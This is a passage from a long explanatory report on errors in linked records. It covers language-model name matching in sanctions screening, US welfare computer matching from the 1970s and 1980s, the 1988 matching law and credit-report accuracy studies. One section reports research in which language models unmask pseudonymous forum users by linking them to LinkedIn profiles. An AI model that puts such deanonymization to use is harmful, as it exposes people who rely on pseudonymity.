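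Name searches can miss people whose names are spelled differently from the record. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) used 12,200 invented customers of a Turkish bank, 1,200 of them based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. An ordinary search for similar names found every listed person whose name was spelled as on the list, but only 69 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding a search that used a language model's numerical representations of names raised the second figure to 74 percent.

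Three language models then reviewed the alerts from the ordinary search and were much better than a date-checking rule at clearing innocent customers. The best model sent 7 of 1,653 on for investigation, while the rule sent 298. The models also cleared 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people they should have caught. Huyut had set the safety test in advance, and the models passed because they missed about as many people as the rule did. He then found that 21 of his invented customers had birth dates that the bank's policy would treat as conflicting with the list. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and every model failed the test. The larger loss still came from the search, which never flagged 31 percent of the people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names and so never passed them to a reviewer.

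Matchers can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained models 1,215 times on nine collections of products, publications, films and similar items, and tested whether models trained on one collection worked on another. Models that processed both records together transferred much better than those that encoded each record separately, especially if they generated a written answer. Larger models weren't reliably better, because they tended to rely more on shortcuts that failed when the data changed. None of the records described people, so the effects may differ in size for police or welfare files.

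A change of script can make a language model less likely to match two names for the same person. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recognised 35.1 percent of the true pairs when both names were in Latin letters and the question was in Marathi. When the same names were in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi, it recognised 8.5 percent. It almost never matched names that belonged to different people. Gemma-2-2b, an even smaller model, accepted 92 percent of the true Devanagari pairs but also about three-quarters of the false ones.

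These figures come from a harder task than ordinary record linkage, since the models had no birth dates or addresses. Much of Qwen's error came from its threshold. Adding one constant to its scores raised its average accuracy on true and false Devanagari pairs from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. A single threshold for everyone may therefore miss many more links in one group than in another. In a community that shares a few surnames, a program that uses an average *u* may instead falsely merge records.

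### Linking accounts without names

People who post under pseudonyms leave out the fields that ordinary linkage depends on. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had openly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the names and links from the forum accounts and tested whether a system using language models could find each profile's matching account among about 89,000. When set so that 99 percent of its answers were correct, the system identified 45.1 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

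The system did much worse when the only clues were opinions about films, matching 2.8 percent of Reddit users across different film forums at the same 99 percent precision. In both tests every person had an account to find, which makes high precision easier to reach. Lermen and colleagues also tested the system on Reddit histories split into earlier and later halves. They estimated that it could still find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is uncertain because such rare matches leave little data.

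People who advertise their own accounts are also probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. But these systems can be useful to an investigator without identifying most people, because they can give no answer for the majority and still be right about most of the people they name.

### Which errors linking can repair

Better linking most directly fixes one of the six kinds of error in records, the attachment of an accurate record to the wrong person. A matcher that compares fathers' names can separate the records of two people named Khalid Mehmood whose fathers' names differ. One that uses first names as well as surnames might have kept the eviction of Lucky Kellener's brother out of Lucky's file.

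Linking can fill in a missing entry if the information exists somewhere else. Many of the outcomes missing from Illinois's arrest file had already reached the state repository, but it had no way to attach them to the right arrests. If a police officer drops a charge and writes nothing down, there is no record to link. A model could predict the outcome from similar cases, but most of the missing outcomes in the Manhattan audit were convictions, so its prediction for Pruitt would probably be wrong.

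Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events nobody recorded. Binette and Steorts discuss killings in El Salvador's civil war, which several organisations documented separately. Suppose one list has 600 victims, another has 500, and 300 are on both. The first list then contains 60 percent of the second. If the lists are independent, the first should also contain about 60 percent of all victims, so there were about 1,000 deaths. The two lists name 800 people between them, which leaves about 200 whom neither recorded. The method doesn't identify those people, and it is sensitive to linking errors. If missed links reduced the apparent overlap to 250, the estimated number of deaths would rise to 1,200.

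Out-of-date records are easier to fix. For example, linking a police warrant to the court order that cancelled it corrects the record, as long as the court entered the order and the police system gives it priority over the warrant.

Wrong entries are harder to repair, although linking often exposes them. If one file gives Pruitt's birth year as 1990 and another gives 1960, someone can investigate. But the program that merges the files may have to choose a value before anyone does, and the usual methods, such as taking the most common or most recent value, can pick the wrong one. These methods are most misleading when several files have copied the same mistake. For example, Turkish law puts UN Security Council sanctions into effect, so a wrong birth date in a UN entry could reappear in Turkey's records and seem to be confirmed when the two are linked.

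Linking can clarify an ambiguous record if another file contains the missing detail. For example, a record of Pruitt attending an anger management course might explain why the prosecutor dropped her case. If no file gives the reason, "dismissed" remains ambiguous no matter how many copies of it the program finds.

Linking records helps least when a record is correct but someone misreads it. Massachusetts officials had already linked the burial accounts to the right people. Linking those accounts to the trust documents might have shown that the money was frozen, but officials would still have needed to know why that mattered. Linking more data also gives officials more to misinterpret.

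### When many sources solve the problem

There is nevertheless a strong argument that combining enough sources can give a reliable answer even if no single source is reliable. Suppose that several files each record whether a court convicted Pruitt, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three files will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

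Many records also exist for purposes unrelated to policing. An employer's payroll might have shown that Terry Rogan was at work in Michigan on the day of one of the California crimes for which police kept arresting him. Many different records together could also help establish whether something happened when nobody recorded it directly. If Pruitt has no sentence, fine, probation file or prison stay, she probably has no conviction, so long as those files are reasonably complete.

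Experimental evidence supports the idea that weak clues can identify a person when combined. At 90 percent precision, the system in the film-forum test by Lermen and colleagues identified 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Newcombe's team relied on the same principle, because no single field in their birth and marriage records was fully reliable.

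The argument holds only if errors in the sources are independent. If all eleven files were copied from one original, they are wrong 10 percent of the time, as the original is. If copying gives all the files the same mistake in only 5 percent of cases, adding more files still cannot bring the error rate below 5 percent. Files can also share mistakes without being copied from each other, as when two clerks read the same misprinted identity card or a person gives the same false name to several agencies.

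The number of sources is therefore a poor measure of how well a fact is confirmed. In the OpenSanctions data, the ten largest sources supply 82 percent of all appearances of people and organisations, so a typical entry probably has fewer independent sources than the total of 293 suggests. The same caution applies to SAVE, a federal search that checks citizenship against several agencies' files. Someone has to trace each entry back to whoever first observed the fact. A birth date may appear in a hospital's records, a school's records and an employer's copy of a passport, but the school and the passport office may both have relied on the hospital's certificate. The charge on Pruitt's rap sheet appears in the state's file, the FBI's copy and a screening firm's copy, all of which trace back to the officer who arrested her.

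## Comparing benefit rolls by computer in the 1970s and 1980s

Welfare agencies usually linked records by Social Security number, which avoided much of the guesswork of matching names and birth dates. A state could compare its welfare roll with a payroll or a bank's list of depositors and pull out every number that appeared in both. This was a cheap way to find people who might be cheating, but the agency still had to find out whether the two records belonged to the same person and whether that person had broken any rule.

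OTA described the procedure in a 1986 study of federal record systems. Programmers first put the two files into the same format. Because early matches had shown that Social Security numbers were often wrong, programmers might also screen out impossible numbers or have the program compare the first few letters of the surname as well. Each pair of records that agreed was a hit. Staff then had to check by hand that both records belonged to the same person and that there was reason to suspect fraud. The agency should have sent a notice reducing or ending the person's benefits only after this check. Checking was the most laborious and expensive step, and an agency in a hurry could be tempted to skip it, as agencies were again with later automated debt programs.

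Agencies used some matches to find people missing from a file. The Selective Service searched driving licence records and the "birthday club" list of an ice cream parlour chain for young men who had not registered for the draft. According to the Los Angeles Times, a father in Palo Alto complained after the agency sent his home a letter based on a mistake in the birthday club list. The chain had little reason to look for such a mistake, which would probably have cost it no more than a free cone.

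### Project Match

A few states began comparing welfare rolls with wage records in the early 1970s. The first major federal match was Project Match, which Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), announced in November 1977. HEW wanted to find federal employees who were fraudulently receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash welfare program. It compared federal payrolls with the AFDC rolls of 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia.

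The Privacy Act of 1974 was an obstacle because it generally barred agencies from disclosing personal records without consent. It made an exception for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency had collected the records. The Civil Service Commission and the Department of Defense held the payroll tapes and did not want to release them. The Commission's general counsel pointed out that nobody had collected the information to detect welfare abuse. He also objected that there was not yet evidence that any particular employee had probably broken the law.

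Both agencies eventually released the tapes. The Commission argued that HEW could have obtained the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Defense Department declared the match a new routine use. When federal personnel officials asked whether they should notify the employees, the Justice Department argued against notification, saying that Project Match was a law enforcement program.

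By March 1978, HEW had identified 7,100 employees who were possibly ineligible for the welfare they received. Appearing in both files did not prove fraud, because a poorly paid employee with children could qualify for AFDC. A caseworker needed to know the family's size and income to tell whether a payment was wrong. OTA reports that the match produced more information than officials could adequately follow up, so the 7,100 figure is not a reliable measure of fraud. Califano nevertheless called for more matching and tried to get files from private companies.

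### The Massachusetts bank match

In 1982, Massachusetts compared its welfare rolls with bank records and found about 600 people whose accounts seemed to hold more than the rules allowed. It sent termination notices to about 160 of them. More than 110 of these notices were based on incorrect information, consistent with Allan Rodgers's figure of 70 percent.

That rate applies to the notices and may not hold for all 600 hits. The share of hits that were correct could range from about 8 percent, if none of the other 440 people had too much money, to about 82 percent, if all of them did. The figures also don't show how many people the state missed, such as recipients with savings in another state or in an account under a mistyped number.

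The account in Raulinea Howard's case belonged to someone with a similar Social Security number, so either one of the files contained a wrong number or the program had accepted a near match. The welfare office could probably have found the mistake by asking the bank for the depositor's name.

Calling the bank would not have helped the elderly recipients with burial trusts, because the bank would have confirmed the name, number and balance, making the welfare office more confident in a wrong decision. A useful check had to test both whether the record was accurate and whether the facts justified ending benefits.

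### What agencies knew about their hits

OTA asked federal agencies about the matches they carried out from 1980 to April 1985. Eleven cabinet departments and a few independent agencies reported 110 matching programs. A program could involve several matches, and OTA gives the total number of matches as 553 in one place and about 700 in another. The annual number of matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984.

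Agencies gave OTA complete figures for only 20 percent of the matches: the number of records compared, the number of hits and the percentage of hits verified. In those matches, the share of hits that agencies had verified as accurate ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

| Agency | People sought | Records compared | Hits | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | Its employees who were collecting unemployment benefits | 22,000 | 98 | About 10% |
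| Veterans Administration | Federal employees and pensioners wrongly receiving veterans' compensation | About 15 million | 5,166 | About 23% |
| Department of Education | Current and former federal employees behind on student loans | About 10 million | 46,860 | 100%, according to officials |

The Veterans Administration verified about 1,190 hits and left nearly 4,000 unverified. Even if all the unverified hits were false, the match would have wrongly flagged only about one record in 3,800. Most of its hits would still have been wrong, which can happen when the base rate is very low.

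An agency's verification rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many hits its staff tried to verify, because an unverified hit is not necessarily false. Staff may not have checked it yet, or may have checked it without reaching a firm answer. If the Veterans Administration investigated all 5,166 hits and rejected those it didn't verify, precision was 23 percent. If it investigated only 1,500, precision among those was about 79 percent, and the accuracy of the other 3,666 was unknown.

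Agencies may also have meant different things by "verified". To verify a student-loan hit, the Department of Education might have needed only to confirm that the delinquent borrower and the federal employee were the same person. The Veterans Administration also had the harder task of deciding whether the compensation was improper. The department's 100 percent figure may therefore be due more to what it was checking than to better records.

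The Department of Housing and Urban Development searched five cities for tenants of federally assisted housing who had not reported all their income. The computer flagged 6 to 54 percent of the records, depending on the city, and the department verified 13 to 55 percent of the hits. Valid hits came from 0.8 to 29 percent of the records.

Multiplying the two lowest rates gives 0.8 percent, and multiplying the two highest gives about 30 percent. This suggests that the verification rate was lowest in the city with the fewest hits and highest in the city with the most. Base rates could explain this pattern, since a hit is more likely to be correct where more tenants have unreported income. The cities may also have differed in the quality of their wage records or the effort their staff put into checking.

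OTA could not get verification figures for most of the matches, so these examples can't be averaged into an error rate for all federal matching. But they show that some agencies needed to reject or investigate a large majority of their hits before they could safely act.

### Shattuck and Kusserow on suspicion

In 1984, the journal *Communications of the ACM* published *Computer matching*, a debate about whether to ban the technique. John Shattuck, who had testified on the subject for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that matching threatened individual rights. The inspector general Richard Kusserow defended the practice.

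Shattuck argued that investigators should have some reason to suspect a person before searching that person's records. In a match, they search the records of everyone in a group, such as welfare recipients, and use the results to decide whom to suspect. He also argued that matching undermined the presumption of innocence, because a person the computer flagged might have to prove that the hit was wrong.

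Courts gave opponents of matching little help. In 1975, a federal district court allowed officials to compare veterans' disability benefits with Social Security benefits, rejecting a privacy claim by a man who had not reported his Social Security income. The next year, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records. OTA thought the same reasoning might apply to records held by the government. Public opinion was also against Shattuck, at least on welfare. In a 1979 survey, 87 percent of respondents thought the government was justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records.

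Kusserow argued that the government needed matching to root out waste and fraud. He later told the Los Angeles Times that matching intruded less than a human investigator, who would have to read entire personal files, including many that proved irrelevant. In 1985, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, compared matching with home visits. Its report, *Eligibility Verification And Privacy In Federal Benefit Programs*, says that a match can affect many more people, but that some people consider it less intrusive than having a caseworker enter their home.

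A lot of money was also at stake, since GAO put erroneous payments in federal benefit programs at several billion dollars a year. An earlier GAO review, cited by OTA, had attributed about $867 million of errors in five welfare programs to recipients who had not properly reported their income and assets. Some of these people may have made honest mistakes, however. HEW's inspector general had estimated in 1978 that client fraud accounted for only 3 percent of the department's losses from mismanagement, misuse and fraud, so matching could recover money and still leave most of those losses in place.

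Better data won't answer Shattuck's objection to searching people's records without suspicion, because if such searches are wrong, they are wrong even when every hit is correct. Shattuck's other objection, about innocence, depends more on what the agency does with a hit. An agency that investigates before it acts, and gives the person a chance to explain, no longer treats the hit as proof of guilt.

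Kusserow's proposal would have required less checking than that. He suggested that in large matches officials could verify only a sample of the hits and then take action, proceeding cautiously where they had doubts about an individual. If a match produced 5,000 hits and officials found that 180 of a sample of 200 were correct, they could estimate that about 500 of the 5,000 people didn't belong on the list, but they would have identified only 20 of them. The others might not look doubtful. Howard's hit, for example, showed a large balance in an account that seemed to be hers.

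A sample is a good way to decide whether a match is worth continuing, and it would quickly have exposed a 70 percent error rate in Massachusetts. But an agency can't determine from a sample whether to end a particular person's benefits.

### Whether matching saved money

Supporters of matching often cited the overpayments it uncovered, but agencies did not always recover the money. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinated federal efforts against fraud, collected figures on several matches. One match between Labor Department and Tennessee Valley Authority records cost about $17,200 and identified $35,000 in overpayments, of which officials recovered $2,500.

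Costs also varied widely. A match of tax and Labor Department records cost at least $1.15 million, including $1 million for staff to verify hits, and identified $103,000 in overpayments. Another, of federal personnel and Social Security records, cost less than $150,000 and identified $9.1 million. OTA said these figures were among the most complete available and concluded that there was no firm evidence on whether matching was cost-effective overall. Of the 37 agency units that reported matching, only three said they did cost-benefit analyses beforehand, and only four said they did them afterwards.

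The strongest evidence for matching came from David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, who studied wage matching by welfare agencies in four places. In their annual figures, mainly for 1982, the benefits of matching exceeded its costs at every site.

| Site | Costs | Benefits | Benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer County, New Jersey | $786,821 | $932,958 | 1.19 |
| Camden County, New Jersey | $753,662 | $1,452,367 | 1.93 |
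| San Joaquin County, California | $308,128 | $762,355 | 2.47 |
| New Hampshire | $264,856 | $707,316 | 2.67 |

Greenberg and Wolf considered their test conservative because they couldn't measure some benefits, such as deterring people from hiding income. They estimated that matching could save about 1 or 2 percent in the food stamp and AFDC programs if it worked as well nationwide. But they had deliberately chosen systems that were functioning well, with adequate wage data, enough staff to follow up hits and supervisors committed to the program. They warned that matching might be ineffective without these conditions.

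Their list of costs covered staff, computers and other agency expenses, but not the time a client spent disproving a hit or the rent she couldn't pay in the meantime. Their benefits included savings from reducing or ending payments, so a wrongful termination that nobody reversed could be counted as a saving. Removing 16 percent of the estimated benefits would have eliminated the gain in Mercer County, while at the New Hampshire site it would have taken about 63 percent. There is no evidence that wrongful cuts were nearly this common at well-run sites, but they could matter a great deal at an agency that didn't check its hits.

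In a 1986 study of how to measure the costs and benefits of computer matching, GAO recommended counting the effects on everyone involved, including clients, third parties and the general public. By that measure, a match could save an agency money and still do more harm than good. However, an agency judging its own performance could see its savings much more easily than the harm to others.

### The 1988 Act

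In guidelines issued in 1979, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversaw agencies' compliance with the Privacy Act, told agencies to run a match only if its financial benefit significantly outweighed its costs and any potential harm to individuals. Agencies made quick estimates to satisfy the requirement, and OMB never disapproved a match. OMB dropped the cost-benefit analysis when it revised the guidelines in 1982. Two years later, the Deficit Reduction Act required agencies running AFDC, food stamps, Medicaid and several other programs to verify information independently before they reduced or ended anyone's benefits.

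Congress set broader rules in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which still governs much of the data sharing between federal agencies. Ortiz (2022) explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* that agencies had to tell applicants that their records might be compared, and repeat the notice periodically. Agencies also had to publish a notice of each matching program 30 days before it began in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, which few benefit recipients are likely to have read.

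The Act's most important protection was that, after a hit, an agency could not suspend, reduce, end or finally deny benefits until it had independently verified the information. Where relevant, it had to check how much money was involved, when the person had it and whether the person could use it. Under this rule, caseworkers in Massachusetts would have had to ask whether recipients could spend their burial money. The agency also had to tell the person what it had found and allow 30 days to contest it.

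Congress loosened these rules in 1990. If a benefit program's own law or regulations set a different deadline for contesting a finding, that deadline now applied, even if it was shorter than 30 days. The Act required each participating agency to set up a committee of officials called a data integrity board. The board could now also waive independent verification if the information was limited to the person's identity and the benefits another agency had paid, and if the board had a "high degree of confidence" that the information was accurate.

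This exception is reasonable for some hits, since an agency should know how much it has paid someone. But an accurate payment record can still be linked to the wrong person, and the exception then removes the check most likely to reveal the mistake. It could not have applied to the Massachusetts errors, because bank balances are not benefits paid by a government agency. OMB proposed guidance in 1991 on what would justify a high degree of confidence, but never finalized it.

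The boards also had to approve agreements for each match and review estimates of its costs and benefits. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 447 agreements at 14 federal agencies and examined 277 in depth. Clarke and Dixon's *Computer-Matching* (1994) reports that in 41 percent of cases, agencies had not tried to estimate costs, benefits or both. The remaining estimates left out reasonable costs and benefits and did not adequately support the claimed savings, and agencies did not check afterwards whether the savings had appeared.

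GAO found no case in which a board had refused a proposed match or permanently cancelled an existing one. The boards had generally accepted analyses with severe flaws, so the lack of refusals doesn't show that agencies were proposing only sound matches. GAO also found no evidence that the boards used the Act's privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match. These findings about approval don't establish whether caseworkers were verifying hits before cutting benefits, which mattered more to someone in Howard's position.

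The approval process may have prevented some matches even though the boards never refused one. When GAO returned to the subject in 2014, officials from inspector general offices at four agencies said that the length of the process and the need for board approval discouraged them from matching. The delay would have discouraged accurate matches as well as inaccurate ones, and an official with poor data who was willing to wait could still expect approval.

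## Errors in consumer credit reports

A lender that finds an unpaid debt on an applicant's credit report doesn't have to verify the debt before rejecting the application, whereas the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires federal agencies to verify a computer match before they cut someone's benefits. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and its amendments, the lender can reject the application immediately, provided it tells the applicant that a credit report was a reason. The applicant may then ask to see the report and dispute it, so any checking usually happens after the decision and only at the applicant's request.

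### How a debt becomes a credit score

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million Americans. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, examined the files' accuracy for Congress. According to its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other organisations voluntarily send the bureaus information. Most lenders report electronically each month, listing each customer's balance and any late payments, along with the customer's name, address and any other identifying details they have. The bureau uses those details to decide whose file each account belongs in.

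When Joan Pruitt applies for a car loan, the lender sends her details to a bureau, which retrieves the file it believes is hers. A formula then turns her accounts, late payments and unpaid debts into a credit score, which ranks her by how likely she is to fall seriously behind on a loan. The widely used FICO scores run from 300 to 850. FICO has estimated that a single payment 30 days late would take 90 to 110 points off a score of 780, but 60 to 80 points off a score of 680. A false entry can therefore lower a score most for someone with an otherwise clean record.

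Lenders use credit scores to approve loans and set interest rates, and insurers and telephone companies use them to set prices. Landlords also check credit reports, and employers can buy a version that leaves out the score and birth date.

### Two people in one file

Many of the records that reach the credit bureaus have no Social Security number, and the bureaus don't require lenders to supply one when they ask for a report. The Federal Trade Commission found that the bureaus will even accept a number that doesn't match if the other details match well enough. This keeps a consumer's accounts together when a clerk mistypes a digit, but it can also put a stranger's account in that consumer's file.

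Suppose Jane Pruitt, who is eighteen years older than Joan and has similar records, fails to pay a $640 dental bill. A debt collector reports the debt under "J. Pruitt", with an address where both women once lived but no birth date or Social Security number. If the bureau puts the debt in Joan's file, it has created a mixed file, and Jane's later debts may end up there too.

Court records were especially hard to match to the right person. By one estimate from around 2012, only 3 percent included a Social Security number. In 2017, after a settlement with state attorneys general, the bureaus began requiring these records to include a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a birth date. Nearly all civil judgments did not meet this requirement and disappeared from credit reports.

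### What the FTC found

The FTC began with a random sample of 174,680 people from the bureaus' files. Its pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their reports, so it sent them proportionally more invitations. It also offered $75 to people with below-average scores and $25 to others. Only 3.9 percent of those invited took part, but the final group of 1,001 was similar to the bureaus' population in credit scores, age, sex and region.

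Each participant reviewed their reports from all three bureaus by telephone with a researcher, for a total of 2,968 reports. When a participant found an error that could affect a score, the researcher drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and mailed to the bureau. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports and compared the scores.

Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26 percent) disputed information in their credit reports. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 of them, or 21 percent of all participants, and 129 people's credit scores changed. For more than half of them, no score changed by 20 points or more. But for 52 people, or 5.2 percent of the sample, a score rose enough to put them in a better risk category for car loans, which could mean a lower interest rate.

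The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This test is imperfect because a lender may change a disputed entry without checking it, or may insist that a false entry is true. The corrections raised scores by more than 25 points on 62 reports, about 2 percent of the total. If participants had been right about everything they disputed, 150 reports, or about 5 percent, would have gained that much.

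The study also missed some errors. Participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them, so the study can't show how often a mistake improves someone's score. It also couldn't measure how often a bureau sends a lender the wrong person's report, because participants reviewed reports that the researchers had obtained for them. The study covered credit reports, so its error rates don't apply to the wider background checks that employers and landlords buy.

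According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), researchers tried about a year later to reach 179 participants who still had at least one disputed item unchanged, and interviewed 121 of them. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, while 84 still believed something was wrong. Half of the 84 had decided to give up, most often because the error didn't seem important or they weren't interested in pursuing it. Lack of time was another common reason.

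Forty-nine people said no bureau had told them the result of their dispute, though some may have forgotten the letter or thrown it away as junk mail. About half of the 56 who remembered getting a notice said it included no reason for leaving the entry unchanged.

The follow-up also tested a common complaint, that errors come back after a bureau removes them. This had happened to only two of 202 people. In one case, a debt of $487 returned as $817, and putting it back into the original report lowered the man's score from 607 to 576, below a lending threshold. He still said the debt wasn't his, but thought disputing it again would be a waste of time.

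### One error rate per person and another per report

The credit bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, paid for an earlier study by the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC). PERC (2011) reported that less than 1 percent of credit reports had errors that could harm consumers. Much of the gap between this figure and the FTC's 5.2 percent arises because the two figures measure different things.

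PERC counted reports, whereas the FTC's 5.2 percent is a share of people. In the FTC's study, corrections moved 65 of the 2,968 reports, or 2.2 percent, into a better risk category. These reports belonged to 5.2 percent of the people, because most people with an error that affected their risk category had it on only one of their three reports. Participants in PERC's study reviewed reports from one or more bureaus, about 1.7 reports each on average.

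In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) compared the two studies' results report by report. PERC's participants had disputed fewer of the errors they found than the FTC's had, so Turner and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if those who didn't file disputes had done so with the same success as those who did.

| Share of reports | FTC | PERC | PERC, adjusted for undisputed errors |
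|---|---|---|---|
| Score rose after a dispute | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 2.0% | Just under 1% | 1.9% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 2.2% | Just under 0.6% | 1.2% |

After this adjustment the studies mostly agree, although people who don't dispute an error may have weaker cases than those who do. The remaining gap in the last row may come from the studies' different scoring models and risk categories.

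Turner and colleagues warn readers not to confuse rates per report with rates per person, but they make that mistake in their own abstract, which gives the FTC's 2.2 percent of reports as a share of "participants". A handout in a Utah legislative file, *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, used the same finding for its headline figure of 97.8 percent. That fairly describes the share of reports without a serious error, but a legislator could easily conclude that only one person in 45 had such an error, when the FTC had found about one in 19.

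The more useful rate depends on how lenders use the reports. The rate per report is closer to the risk that a single purchased report is wrong. The rate per person shows how many people have a serious error in at least one report, which could affect them if a lender relies on that report. A lender that averages all three scores reduces the effect of an error in one of them. In the FTC study, 4.1 percent of people had at least one score that changed by 30 points or more, but only 1.6 percent had an average change that large.

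### How a source confirms its own mistake

Suppose that, at the time of the FTC study, Joan Pruitt found Jane's dental debt on her report and disputed it online. She would have had to choose one or two of 29 codes to describe the problem, such as the code for an account that wasn't hers. If the bureau couldn't settle the dispute itself, it would have sent the collector an electronic form through a network called e-OSCAR. The form contained the codes and up to 255 characters of explanation, but generally not any documents she had sent.

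A clerk at the collection agency then compares the form with the agency's own records. They list a $640 debt for J. Pruitt, the same as the agency reported, so the clerk marks the debt as verified. The bureau keeps it on Joan's report and tells her that the agency has confirmed it. But the clerk has established only that the bureau copied the agency's record correctly. To find the mistake, someone would have had to ask the dentist which Pruitt was the patient.

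In industry figures for a 120-day period around 2011, suppliers verified 22 percent of disputed items as reported, changed 61 percent and deleted about 13 percent. Many large lenders automatically updated an account when someone disputed it, so a "change" might be only last month's new balance. The person was therefore not necessarily right in the three-quarters of disputes that led to a change or deletion. Bureaus had to remove or correct another 4 percent because the supplier missed the deadline, whether or not the debt was real.

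The network has since improved. The trade association told the FTC that by the end of 2013 people could upload documents, and lenders had to look at them before finishing an investigation. Documents help most when they can prove that something happened, such as a payment. Joan would have to prove that she never visited a dentist, and a copy of her driving licence would help only if the collector had Jane's birth date to compare with it.

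### Volunteers and complaints

No later study has repeated the FTC's method on a comparable national sample. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, asked volunteers to check their credit reports in 2021, and 34 percent found at least one error. In a 2024 project with the advocacy group WorkMoney, 44 percent did. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, so these figures are not reliable estimates of the national error rate or evidence that reports got worse between the two projects. Many of the errors were wrong names or addresses, which don't affect a credit score.

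The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus, received more than 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. The share of people with errors cannot have grown thirtyfold, since the Federal Trade Commission had already found in 2012 that 21 percent of people had errors corrected. The CFPB blames the increase on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf, sometimes about accurate debts. One person can also file many complaints.

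The credit bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The CFPB warns that companies had been using different definitions of relief, so the increase is hard to interpret.

The bureaus also responded differently to complaints. Sichelman's *How to Resolve Issues in a Homebuyer's Credit Report* describes a March 2026 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as it once had and Experian was hardly granting any. Equifax's rate had not fallen similarly, possibly because it had agreed to fix its procedures in a January 2025 settlement with the CFPB. The CFPB had found, among other failings, that Equifax ignored documents people sent with their disputes, and fined it $15 million. The difference between the bureaus suggests that a flood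 of bogus complaints was not the whole explanation, because it should have reduced relief similarly at all three.

In 2026, the CFPB began requiring people to file a dispute with a credit bureau before complaining to the government about an error. Kiplinger's *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* reports that the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, expects this to discourage people from disputing errors. The requirement will probably reduce the number of complaints even if credit reports become no more accurate.

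### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer obtained a TransUnion credit report with an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. A salesman refused to sell him the car, and Ramirez's wife bought it instead.

TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had Ramirez's birth date but didn't check it against the list, even though a federal appeals court had ruled against the company in 2010 over a similar match. In that case, TransUnion had linked Sandra Cortez to a Colombian drug trafficker, although their birth dates were nearly 27 years apart.

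Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of them could not sue for damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. The majority let those people sue because their injury resembled defamation, a harm that courts have long recognised. The other 6,332 could not sue because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files during that period, which the majority compared to leaving a defamatory letter in a desk drawer.

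Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to accurate handling of their own file, and that violating this right was enough for a lawsuit. The majority's position is reasonable if the purpose of damages is to compensate people for past harm. But TransUnion used the same careless procedure for everyone, and a person could sue only if a business happened to request their report. The ruling therefore weakened the incentive to fix a bad matching rule before it stopped someone from buying a car.

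### Why errors have persisted

Lenders buy credit reports and supply most of the accounts in them. The people in the files can't take their records elsewhere. The FTC points out that credit bureaus still have a reason to be accurate, since lenders want to lend to people who will repay. But lenders lose more from some mistakes than from others.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays a car loan and loses $8,000 when one defaults. Suppose also that applicants with a true collection entry always default, and those with a false one always repay. The lender then makes more money by rejecting everyone with an entry than by ignoring the entries, as long as more than one entry in nine is true. It would prefer better data, but rejecting these applicants can still be the better choice when most of the entries are false.

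The industry can be right that credit reports predict repayment even when many individual reports are wrong. For example, a score might place 1,000 borrowers in a high-risk group, 950 of them correctly and 50 because of errors. If the 950 have a 10 percent chance of default and the 50 have a 2 percent chance, about 96 of the 1,000 will default. That is 9.6 percent, very close to the 10 percent the lender expected. Each of the 50 may meanwhile pay a high interest rate for years. Their repayments won't reveal the mistake, because most of the correctly classified borrowers repay too. Applicants whom the lender rejects provide no repayment record.

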